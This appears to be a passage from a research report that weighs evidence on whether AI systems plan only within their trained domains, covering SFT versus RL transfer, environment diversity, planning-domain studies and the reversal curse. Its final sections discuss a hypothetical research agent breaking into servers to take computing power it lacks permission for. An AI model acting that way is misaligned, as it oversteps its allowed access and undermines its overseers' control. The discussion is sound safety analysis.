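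The comparison is less clear on the other reasoning tests. The paper reports an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for SFT, but applying its formula to its scores gives about 84 and 86. Both figures depend mostly on ACPBench, where the base model scored so low that any decent result is a large relative gain. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for SFT.

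ACPBench is also the test closest to the subject of premise 3, and SFT did slightly better on it. But neither score shows that a model learned planning skills from mathematics.

A second SFT version, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, scored 69.3% on ACPBench but barely improved on the AIME, from 13.0% to 16.0%. The base model had more likely failed to give its answers in a usable form, which any of the three kinds of training fixed. Programming is better evidence of transfer, because reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points, while SFT lowered it by 8.

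### New rules for a familiar game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same tasks they had trained on, but with different rules. In one task, a card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king, a model could learn 3 × 10 − 4 − 2 in training, but under the new rule it needs something like 13 + 2 × 4 + 3. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through a city. It trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right".

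| Task, under the new rule | Before further training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success rate (%) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, correct steps (%) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

These results are for the text versions of the tasks, and the versions with images showed the same pattern. SFT made the model perform worse under new rules than before, most likely because the model kept applying the old ones. Reinforcement learning helped, though the model still succeeded only 15% of the time in the card game. It also depended on some imitation, since Chu and colleagues first needed a round of SFT to get the model to answer in a stable format.

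Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, then tested whether it could recognize 347 true theorems. The base model recognized 27%. After training to imitate counterexamples, it recognized none and made up counterexamples instead. Further training with a reward only for valid counterexamples raised the figure to 65%, even though every statement in that training was also false. A reward that also gave partial credit produced equally good counterexamples but raised recognition to only 34%. So the choice of reward can affect transfer even when it makes no difference on the trained task.

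Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may generalize worse than reinforcement learning (RL) partly because of the examples it trains on. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering those examples to close the gap.

### Letter puzzles and small models

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that step-by-step reasoning works only near the training data. They tested this on models trained only on letter puzzles. One operation in these puzzles moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to imitate solutions that included the intermediate step.

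The models solved every problem when the test used combinations of operations from training, but only 0.01% of problems when it used new combinations of the same two operations. For example, models that had practised every combination except moving the first letter twice wrote the correct intermediate step every time but then almost always gave the wrong answer. When the researchers reversed the order of two different operations, the models wrote the wrong steps but reached the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. In both cases the models seem to have followed the nearest familiar pattern.

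Changes of length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Models trained only on one-step problems couldn't solve two-step ones. Inserting a stray token into a problem hurt performance more than deleting or replacing a token.

These results show that a model can write fluent, correct-looking steps without having a general method. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in large models. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and size made little difference. But all of these models trained on the same tiny set of operations, which did little to teach them that operations can be combined freely. Frontier models train on far more procedures, combined in many more ways, so making a model bigger without giving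 it more varied data is not a good test of what scale does in practice.

Zhao and colleagues found the same trends after fine-tuning two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles. This is stronger evidence, but Huan and colleagues found that narrow imitation can damage skills a model already had, so the fine-tuning may have partly caused the failures. The experiment also doesn't show whether RLVR would have produced the same brittleness, because the models were trained by imitation. The failures were also easy to repair, since a model quickly learned unseen combinations once they made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

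### Whether the training adds anything to the base model

Reinforcement learning could improve scores on many tasks without teaching a model anything it couldn't already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is what happens. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a certain problem on each independent attempt, then

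$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. A high pass@256 therefore indicates that a model can find a solution, even if it rarely does.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In another experiment, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

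The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest questions it had solved on GSM8K, and for 24 of them found at least one with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain this result. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and sometimes narrows the range of problems it can solve. Imitating a stronger model did extend that range. They left open whether much more RLVR, or training with many rounds of interaction with an environment, would also extend it.

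A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including some from a test outside the training data, but the model lost its ability to solve others. The paper attributes these losses to overtraining. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that researchers should measure separately what a model discovers, what it makes more reliable and what it loses. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about three-quarters of the time.

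A more fundamental reply is that making each step more reliable can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases this reply on how errors compound over a long chain of reasoning, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the plan about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model will complete the plan more than a third of the time. It has then gained an ability by the standard of pass@256, although it has learned no new kind of step.

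Evidence from inside the models is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and became significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, since the two papers measured different things.

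*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes a middle position on which researchers agree more. RLVR can teach models to combine skills from pretraining, but it is unclear whether it can teach entirely new skills. Theoretical work suggests that the base model often needs to produce good solutions some of the time before RLVR begins. The contents of pretraining therefore matter for premise 3, because a base model trained on a lot of text about negotiation and deception may already have the component skills for planning in those domains.

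Even if Yue and colleagues are right, RLVR still matters for safety because greater reliability makes a plan usable. An agent that finds a workable plan once in 256 attempts is not much use if it can't tell which attempt succeeded, and in the real world it may get only one attempt. But RLVR doesn't improve every form of reliability. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) found that it raised a model's average score on one mathematics test from 71.0% to 76.2%, while the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts fell from 82.6% to 82.2%.

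### A method learned and then abandoned

Pang and Wang tested whether a model keeps using a good method as problems get harder. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce it. In one function, each output digit is the absolute difference between two neighboring input digits. For the output 22, a model can reason that the two input digits must differ by 2 and write down 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. A model can also guess complete strings and check each one, which they call enumeration.

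After RLVR on 18 such functions, the model solved about 90% of problems with six functions it had not seen. It used derivation in 85% of its attempts. The researchers then made the problems harder in four ways:

- more answers, with three to six inputs required instead of two
- longer outputs, with six to ten digits instead of four to six
- both of these changes together
- new functions whose outputs are longer or shorter than their inputs

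Accuracy stayed above 80% when only the number of answers changed. On the other three sets, the share of derivation fell below 50%. Accuracy was 6% on the last set, which differed most from training. In most failures, the model kept guessing digits until it ran out of tokens. It had used a better method on unfamiliar functions, but stopped using it where it would have helped most.

The remedy was to give half of the training problems a single solution. For example, a function might reverse a string of digits and add 1 to each digit. Given the output 5317, a model can derive the input by subtracting 1 from each digit to get 4206, then reversing that to get 6024. Guessing would almost always fail, because only one of the 10,000 four-digit strings is right. When a problem has many solutions, guessing succeeds more often and earns more reward. Single-solution problems therefore widen the gap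 in reward between deriving and guessing, which trains the model more strongly to derive its answers.

On the functions that change the length of the string, the new mixture raised the share of derivation from 48% to 92% and accuracy from 6% to 25%. Two repeat runs gave similar results. Both models scored 91% to 92% on the original kind of problem, so the retention ratio rose from about 0.07 to 0.28. The model's use of derivation recovered almost completely, but its skill in carrying it out did not. When the mixture had three one-solution problems for every ordinary one, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate, partly because it made more mistakes in the steps.

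Pang and Wang also ruled out some simpler explanations. The one-solution problems were not harder, and they were less like the test than the original training problems, since the test asked for several answers. Adding more functions of the original kind didn't help, which is relevant to whether a wider range of training environments would. Further evidence came from the models' internal states. Before the original model had written any reasoning, a simple classifier could predict better than chance which method it would use. For the model with mixed training, the classifier could do this only after the model had worked through the function's code. The original model may have chosen a method on first impression, while the other based its choice more on the problem.

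The researchers chose a model that would show this effect. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27% on the basic task after training, and Qwen3-4B reached 98% almost immediately, so neither was suitable. We therefore don't know how common the effect is in stronger models. In a small test on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, adding a version with a strict move limit kept training from collapsing and raised the success rate to about 30%, but the test did not measure transfer.

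A sceptic can point out that the model's choice of method depended on how close a problem was to its training, even though it passed the usual test of generalization by solving unseen problems with a sound method. Anyone reading its reasoning on those problems might have concluded that it had a general procedure. This dependence on training supports premise 1, and it means that good reasoning on one set of new tasks is weak evidence that a model will reason well on harder ones.

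An opponent can reply that the model could use derivation all along, and that changing the training mixture brought it back without any practice on the harder problems. This counts against premise 3, which requires the failure to be a permanent limit. The sceptic can still point to the remaining 75% of failures, but some of those were arithmetic errors, which an agent with a computer could avoid by running code.

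## Whether a wider range of training environments removes the boundary

Most of the models in the transfer experiments trained on only one kind of problem. Opponents of premise 3 also expect training in many different environments to make planning more general.

### Why variety matters more than volume

A model can do well in its training environments by learning either a separate solution for each one or a single procedure that works in all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each separate solution takes up 10 units of the model's capacity, while the shared procedure takes up 500 units, plus 1 unit per environment to connect it to that environment's rules.

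| Training environments | Cost of separate solutions | Cost of a shared procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 505 |
| 50 | 500 | 550 |
| 60 | 600 | 560 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 900 |

The two totals are equal at about 56 environments, where 10N = 500 + N. Below that number, memorizing has the lower total. Generating a million more problems from the same five environments doesn't change the first row, because five separate solutions still cover all of them. Training doesn't always produce the solution with the lowest total, and the environments must have enough in common for a shared procedure to exist. Still, the example shows why adding environments could favor a shared procedure in a way that adding problems from the same environments can't.

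Researchers first studied this effect at scale in video games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates the levels. Their agents were neural networks that saw only the screen. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Every agent practised for 200 million steps, so only the variety of levels changed. Agents that trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had practised, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap.

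In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues always presented the training levels in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Procgen is only indirect evidence about planning, because the agents faced new levels of a familiar game rather than new games, and success depended mainly on recognizing objects and reacting to them.

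### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found a sharper version of the effect in small transformers, the type of network that language models use. Each task had a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model received up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs, x, and an output, y, equal to the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus some noise. It then had to predict the output for new inputs. The researchers varied M, the number of different hidden lists in training.

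They chose this problem because the best possible strategies are known. One relies on the training tasks, and the other works for any task:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{recall}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

$$\hat{w}_{\text{general}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The recall strategy compares the examples with every hidden list from training and averages those lists, giving the most weight to the ones that fit best. The general strategy, ridge regression, calculates w directly from the examples in X and y. In both formulas, σ² is the variance of the noise.

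With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the recall strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards the general strategy. The effect of extra data reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more examples from the same tasks tied the model more closely to those tasks, while above it, the extra examples improved its performance on new ones.

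The threshold also depended on the model. A smaller network crossed it at about 2,900 tasks, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. Both results fit the idea that networks generalize when memorizing becomes harder, since a larger network has more room to memorize. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks needed more variety before they generalized, which gives some reason to doubt that scale will cure brittleness. In Procgen, however, larger networks generalized better, so the effect of size probably depends on the task.

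The new tasks were again very similar to the old ones. All of them were weighted sums of eight numbers, with hidden lists drawn from the same probability distribution. The model learned a general method for one family of problems, which is much narrower than a general method for planning.

### Four hundred environments for a language model

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models. They built 400 environments by hand, each with a question template, a program that generates problems and another that checks answers. The sources included programming competitions, logic puzzles, calculus and classic problems about routes through a network. The model had to work out each answer without running code.

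Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, and the researchers used this. To make a Sudoku puzzle, the generator fills in a complete grid and erases some cells. The checker tests only whether the model's answer obeys the rules, so nobody has to write a program that solves Sudoku. For integrals, the generator starts with a function and gives the model its derivative to integrate. Each environment also adjusts its difficulty. A sorting environment starts with short lists and moves to longer ones once the model solves at least 90% of the hardest current problems.

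To measure the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments at random and generated 50 test problems from each. They built training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the other environments, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. They trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on each set under identical conditions. Every model scored better on the 50 held-out environments when it was trained on more environments. A single environment can generate an unlimited number of problems, so the narrowly trained models weren't short of data.

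A second comparison used a model that had stopped improving. Its developers had trained it for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. Another 3,600 hours on the same data raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. Spending about 1,100 hours on the 400 environments instead raised the score by 3.37 points. The gain is modest, but it is evidence of some transfer because the researchers had not built the environments to resemble the benchmarks.

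The result on held-out environments is harder to interpret. Because the 50 test environments were a random sample of the collection, many may have closely resembled environments in the training set, and adding training environments makes such resemblance more likely. The problems were also single questions with single answers, whereas an agent in an interactive environment has to act, see what happens and adjust its plan.

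### Agents moved to a new environment

Studies of interactive agents found much weaker transfer, though the agents were trained in far fewer environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. The table gives the larger model's scores out of 100.

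| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (finding products in an online shop) | 28.59 | 86.50 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 31.19 | 46.12 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) | 33.63 | 80.88 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.56 | 92.00 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 67.00 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

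The larger model's scores rose by 15 to 65 points in the environments it had trained in but by only 3.4 points on average in others, and the smaller model showed the same pattern. Gains carried over much better from easy tasks to hard ones. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose by 60 points.

After training in BabyAI, the larger model's score in the online shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues traced the drop to BabyAI's practice of listing the available actions at every step. The model came to rely on the list and often failed to produce valid actions without it. Training in SearchQA, by contrast, raised the shopping score by 18 points, probably because both environments reward good search queries. Transfer therefore depended on which habits the two environments had in common.

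The researchers also trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, and tested it in the remaining three. The second environment did not reliably help. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in the shop environment, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Two environments are too few to test the diversity argument, because if that argument is right, a model trained in only two would memorize them. But the result shows that adding an environment can reduce transfer if it rewards a bad habit.

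*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found mostly losses when Llama-3.1-8B agents were tested outside their training environment. The study used four environments, which were WebShop (shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks), Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory. It also tested whether agents did better when they wrote out their reasoning before each action. After training on household tasks, an agent that reasoned explicitly completed 30.5% of the shopping tasks, while an agent trained and tested without explicit reasoning completed 1.0%. Both had improved by more than 50 points on the household tasks, so tests in the training environment would have given little warning of this difference.

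The starting model had already seen shopping data and scored 38.3%, so the 30.5% after household training was a decline. Explicit reasoning limited the loss of an existing skill, but it didn't always help. Agents trained in the shop did slightly better at Sokoban without it.

Prior exposure to an environment also affected what the agents forgot. Liu and colleagues prepared one version of the model by having it imitate examples from the household, shopping and laboratory environments. When that version trained on Sokoban, its success rate in the shopping environment fell by 11% in relative terms, compared with 56% for a version without this preparation. But the preparation had left out Sokoban, and after household training the prepared version got worse at it, while the other version got slightly better.

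The researchers also added variety in a simple way, by inserting irrelevant details into the agent's observations during training, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue. Combined success in the other environments rose in all six comparisons, by 5.7% to 42.5% in relative terms, although some individual scores fell. Success probably rose because varied observations make superficial cues less reliable, which is the mechanism proposed in the diversity argument.

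### Planning domains left out of training

Two studies of classical planning tested transfer to entirely new domains, though neither tested a language model that plans. In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) trained a graph network, which processes objects and the links between them. It receives a formal description of the domain and picks one action at a time, without searching ahead. They trained it on solved problems from seven domains and tested it on an eighth, leaving out each of the eight domains in turn.

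Their network ignores names and represents each term by its role in the rules. In one domain, a robot picks up a ball and drops it in another room. In another, a passenger boards an elevator and gets off at another floor. The words differ, but in both domains one action produces the condition that the next one needs. A network that represents actions this way can apply what it learned in the first domain to the second.

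On large problems from the left-out domains, the network solved 22.6% on average, compared with 3.3% for choosing legal actions at random. In domains it had trained on, it solved 58.3%. Its scores on left-out domains ranged from 68% in a domain about visiting every location to 4% in logistics. The low logistics score doesn't show a failure of transfer, because the network solved only 2.7% of those problems even when it had trained on logistics. Without names, it can't distinguish loading a truck from loading an airplane.

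In a control experiment, Mangannavar and colleagues used the same seven domains to train a version of the network that identified terms by name. It did equally well in trained domains, at 58.9%, but solved nothing in any left-out domain. Another version, which used roles but lacked some information about the goal and explicit links between actions and the conditions they create, solved 0.6%. So training on seven domains was not enough by itself, and the transfer depended on an abstraction that the designers had supplied. A language model has to learn such an abstraction from data. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned something like it, since it kept most of its planning score when random strings replaced the names.

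Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) found almost no transfer in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*. Their system predicts the result of a single action and leaves the planning to other software. A language model with fixed weights converts descriptions of the situation and the action into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a small trained network predicts the embedding of the next situation. The researchers measured how often the true next situation was among the network's top five choices out of 128.

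| What the network had trained on | True result in the top five (%) |
|---|---|
| Other steps from the same problems | 99.7 |
| Other problems in the same domain | 54.6 |
| Eight other domains | 9.2 |
| One other domain | 6.6 |
| Chance | 3.9 |

Training on eight domains instead of one added less than 3 points. The main exception was a network that trained on ferrying cars and reached 22.3% on logistics. Both domains involve moving things between places.

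The training data lacked variety, since its nearly 3 million steps came from only 67 problems. But the embeddings were also poorly suited to the task. With one of the language models, listing the same facts in a different order changed the embedding more than carrying out an action did. Shlomi and colleagues could not determine whether the failure in new domains came from the embeddings or from what the network had learned about actions. The language model also had no opportunity to write out its reasoning about the rules, which might have worked where its embeddings failed.

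### General skill or wider coverage

When broad training does improve scores on new tasks, the model may have learned to plan in general, or there may simply be fewer tasks left that are unfamiliar to it. Let q be the share of test tasks that closely resemble something in training. The average score is then

$$S = q\,S_{\text{near}} + (1-q)\,S_{\text{far}}$$

where S<sub>near</sub> is the score on tasks that resemble the training data and S<sub>far</sub> is the score on the rest. Suppose a model scores 80% on near tasks and 10% on far ones, and a fifth of the test tasks are near. Its average is 24%. If broader training raises the share of near tasks to 70%, the average rises to 59%, although the model is no better at unfamiliar tasks. The average would rise just as much if the share stayed at a fifth and the score on far tasks went from 10% to 54%. Only the second change would count as more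 general planning, and the average can't tell them apart.

The studies also differ in how far their tests were from training, as well as in the systems they tested.

| Study | System | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Game-playing networks that see the screen | Levels of the same game |
| Raventós and colleagues | Small transformers trained on numbers | Weighted sums with different weights |
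| Zeng and colleagues | Language models that answer single questions | Types of puzzle from the same collection |
| Xi and colleagues | Language model agents | Interactive environments |
| Liu and colleagues | A language model agent | Interactive environments, some of them familiar from earlier training |
| Mangannavar and colleagues | A graph network that chooses actions | Planning domains in the same formal language |
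| Shlomi and colleagues | A small network that predicts the result of an action | Planning domains described in words |

Variety helped most clearly in the first three studies, where the tests were closest to training. This is only weak evidence for the coverage explanation, because those studies also used far more variety than the others. None of the seven studies trained a model in hundreds of interactive environments and then tested it in environments unlike any of them.

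An experiment could test whether training on more environments teaches general planning or only widens coverage. Researchers would first choose far test domains, whose actions and rules differ from everything in training, and remove anything similar to them from the training set. They would need to define "far" by the structure of the tasks, because defining it by how badly models do would make the result circular. They would then train the same model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total amount of training each time, and report near and far scores separately. The far score should rise with the number of environments if breadth teaches general planning, and stay flat if it only widens coverage. In the second case, more of the tasks a user might bring would still become near ones.

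For language models, the far domains would have to be newly invented, because pretraining text describes almost every existing game and puzzle. Hiding individual tasks isn't enough, given the doubts about training on games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The test should also give the model a manual and a chance to try actions. Researchers would have to vary both the number and the kind of environments, since Pang and Wang's model improved when some problems had a single solution, but adding more functions of the original kind didn't help.

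The result might fall between the two explanations. In the regression experiment, transformers trained on a limited number of tasks learned a method that worked for every task in the family. Language models might likewise learn to plan in any puzzle with fixed rules and a checkable answer by training on some of them, but still plan badly when other people can change their minds.

### Why coverage matters for safety

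Wider coverage weakens premise 4 because it makes the trained domains more likely to include harmful ones. A company that wants to sell an agent for programming, office work and customer service has good reason to build environments for all three, and skills from each could be misused. Developers can also widen coverage one environment at a time. When Xi and colleagues trained a shopping agent further in TextCraft, its shopping score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32, and training in five environments one after another worked about as well as training in all five together.

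Training environments take effort to build, which slows the growth of coverage. Zeng and colleagues tried using leading language models to build them automatically but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. They also consider it an open problem to build environments for tasks like creative writing, where no program can check the result. Coverage will therefore probably grow faster in programming than in persuasion, though developers could use human or automated judges instead of an exact checker.

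If training in more environments only adds those domains to the ones where a model plans well, a developer with a complete list of the environments could roughly predict where it will plan well, but outsiders without the list could not. If the added variety teaches general planning, the model could also plan well in a domain that nobody trained it in or thought to test. A harmful plan might also combine several domains covered in training, for example by writing software, searching the web and sending convincing messages. The model would have practised each part without ever combining them, and the experiments on single environments don't show whether it could.

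## Whether a system can plan generally in one domain and not in others

According to premise 4 of the argument from brittleness, a system that plans only in trained domains will not plan in dangerous ways. Whether this is true depends on what confines the system's planning to those domains and on which domains contain dangerous plans.

### Two versions of confinement

Let D be the set of domains a developer has trained a system to plan in, and d a domain outside D. c<sub>d</sub> is the chance that the system's plan works when someone asks it to plan in d and gives it as much help as possible. a<sub>d</sub> is the chance that, in ordinary use, the system attempts a plan in d without being asked, when doing so would help with its task.

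If the system cannot plan outside its domains, c<sub>d</sub> is close to zero for every d outside D. If it can but does not, c<sub>d</sub> may be high while a<sub>d</sub> is close to zero. Assuming that unrequested plans work as often as requested ones, the chance that the system carries out a successful plan nobody asked for is

$$P_d = a_d \times c_d$$

Suppose one system attempts such plans half the time and succeeds in 2% of its attempts, while another attempts them 1% of the time and succeeds in 90%. Each produces a successful plan in about 1% of cases. But they are not equally safe, because if a criminal asks for the plan, the first system will succeed 2% of the time and the second 90%, unless it refuses.

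Confinement has to apply to a system's actions as well as its goals. If a research agent breaks into a server to finish an experiment, it is pursuing a research goal through actions in a different domain.

### A research agent short of computing power

Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss such an agent in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue they published unfinished. They use "consequentialism" to mean roughly what this report means by planning, which is choosing actions for their expected results. They imagine an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning research project using the methods a person would use. They agree that this requires planning, since the AI has to set objectives, break them into parts, test ideas and revise them. They disagree about whether the AI would also look for computing power it had no permission to use.

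MacDermott thinks an AI might not think of taking over other people's machines, even if it were capable of breaking into a server. Gillen first took him to mean an AI with a built-in rule against such strategies. Gillen thought an AI like that could exist and remain stable, but that instilling the rule would be about as hard as instilling the right goal. MacDermott instead meant an AI that learned from examples of human work and became good at combining human tactics in new ways. If those tactics didn't include taking over machines, the idea might never come up, and no rule would be needed.

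Gillen then described a spectrum of algorithms. At one end, a program repeats a memorized sequence of actions. At the other, a program chooses every action by working backwards from a target outcome. Programs in between store increasingly abstract patterns, which work in a wider range of situations. MacDermott accepted this description but added that one system can be at different points on the spectrum for different activities. For example, it might search ahead for chess moves but tell jokes by repeating memorized ones.

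He also thinks that breadth of knowledge and breadth of planning can vary independently. An AI could know in detail how to take control of someone else's machines without ever using that knowledge when it plans. A developer could start with a model that knows a great deal but plans badly, then train it to do research. The model might become extremely useful, and even discover some strategies the developer dislikes, without ever searching everything it knows for ways to reach its goal.

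This fits MacDermott's view that learning systems become more capable mainly by storing the results of useful computation, so a better agent may have better habits without doing more search. Efficiency is another reason to expect this, because a network can produce a learned response in one pass, while a search has to generate and compare plans every time. Training may therefore favor habits that suit common situations, and those habits may not carry over to rare ones.

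### The reversal curse

MacDermott's main empirical example is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't retrieve it in the other. A model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. MacDermott points out that such a model would be better at planning how to convince Cruise that you know his mother than how to convince her that you know her son.

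*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its name. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they tested it by using GPT-4 to invent celebrities and descriptions, then pairing them at random. In one training sentence, Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time". When the training sentences for a pair always put the name first, a model prompted with the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

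Newer models still have trouble retrieving facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They then asked about the fact in different words, using both direct and reversed questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they couldn't recall 25% to 33%. The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except when they could choose from a list of answers. The models had the knowledge but didn't retrieve it for some questions, as MacDermott's argument requires.

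However, Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. This supports Gillen's reply that an agent can learn general ways to retrieve knowledge, such as thinking of a hundred related things or considering where the answer might be found. He compares the reversal curse to reciting the alphabet backwards, which most people can't do quickly but can work out. An agent with six months for a project likewise has plenty of time to work out what it can't recall directly.

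*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) gives some support to MacDermott's side. Models trained to fill in hidden parts of sentences could answer reversed questions, but their internal representations of the two directions remained far apart. They had apparently stored each direction as a separate fact. Planning skills might likewise look general because a model has learned each use separately. But these studies tested only the recall of facts, and we don't know whether models have the same trouble thinking of a relevant strategy while they plan.

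### Why research might not stay confined

Gillen's main reply is that research constantly requires people to notice what they don't know, find it out and use it. An AI capable of original research must have learned this pattern across thousands of different situations. Looking for computing power follows the same pattern. The AI notices that it needs more, finds out who has some, tries to get access and looks elsewhere if that fails. Gillen sees nothing that distinguishes this from normal research, so he expects such an AI to do it too.

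The same pattern can also widen the domain in which an AI plans. A biologist who needs statistics for an experiment learns some, and a research agent would likewise learn whatever subject its project required. The set D would then grow as the agent worked, and the developer could no longer determine its limits from the list of training environments.

Gillen also argues that research requires robust planning, meaning planning that still works when a completely new obstacle appears. Memorized plans are least useful then. He says a single success doesn't show that an AI can plan robustly, because the AI may be repeating something it has seen. An observer would need to know the AI's history and watch it overcome many different new obstacles.

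His central claim compares distances from the training data. He says that in any truly novel six-month project he could find more than ten steps that are further from the training data than the plan to get computing power. Let δ be a task's distance from training and r the greatest distance at which the AI still plans well. If it succeeds at a novel research step n, and the harmful plan h is closer to training, then

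$$\delta(h) < \delta(n) \le r$$

so the harmful plan is also within the AI's range.

This argument works only if a single number can measure distance and the AI plans well at every distance up to r. Tests by Xi and colleagues give reason to doubt both assumptions, because transfer between two environments depended on which habits they had in common. An AI could likewise go far beyond its training in mathematics but not in dealing with people. Gillen admits that his notion of difference is not well defined, though he thinks almost any reasonable measure would support his conclusion.

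MacDermott said he had no refutation but would rather discuss what the AI tends to do than what it can do. Gillen agreed that he had also meant what it tends to do. But Gillen's comparison of distances shows only that the AI could make the plan. To conclude that it would try, he also needs his claim that an agent's general procedure for getting what it lacks starts whenever the agent lacks something. MacDermott doubts that the procedure would start in every context.

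### Altered riddles and reasoning models

At the time of the dialogue, Gillen thought that language models mostly lacked robust planning. His evidence was that when someone makes a well-known riddle easier, the models still give an answer suited to the original. For example, if a farmer has to cross a river with only a goat, in a boat that holds them both, a model that has seen the traditional riddle many times might still plan several crossings and bring in a wolf and a cabbage.

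Gillen doesn't think such failures reveal much about a system that plans through written reasoning, as OpenAI's o1 began to do. He argues that in such a system, another algorithm runs on top of the language model. The model produces words that together carry out a procedure, such as proposing a plan, looking for a flaw and trying something else. This procedure may generalize quite differently from how the model completes familiar riddles, just as long division works on new numbers even for someone who learned it by rote.

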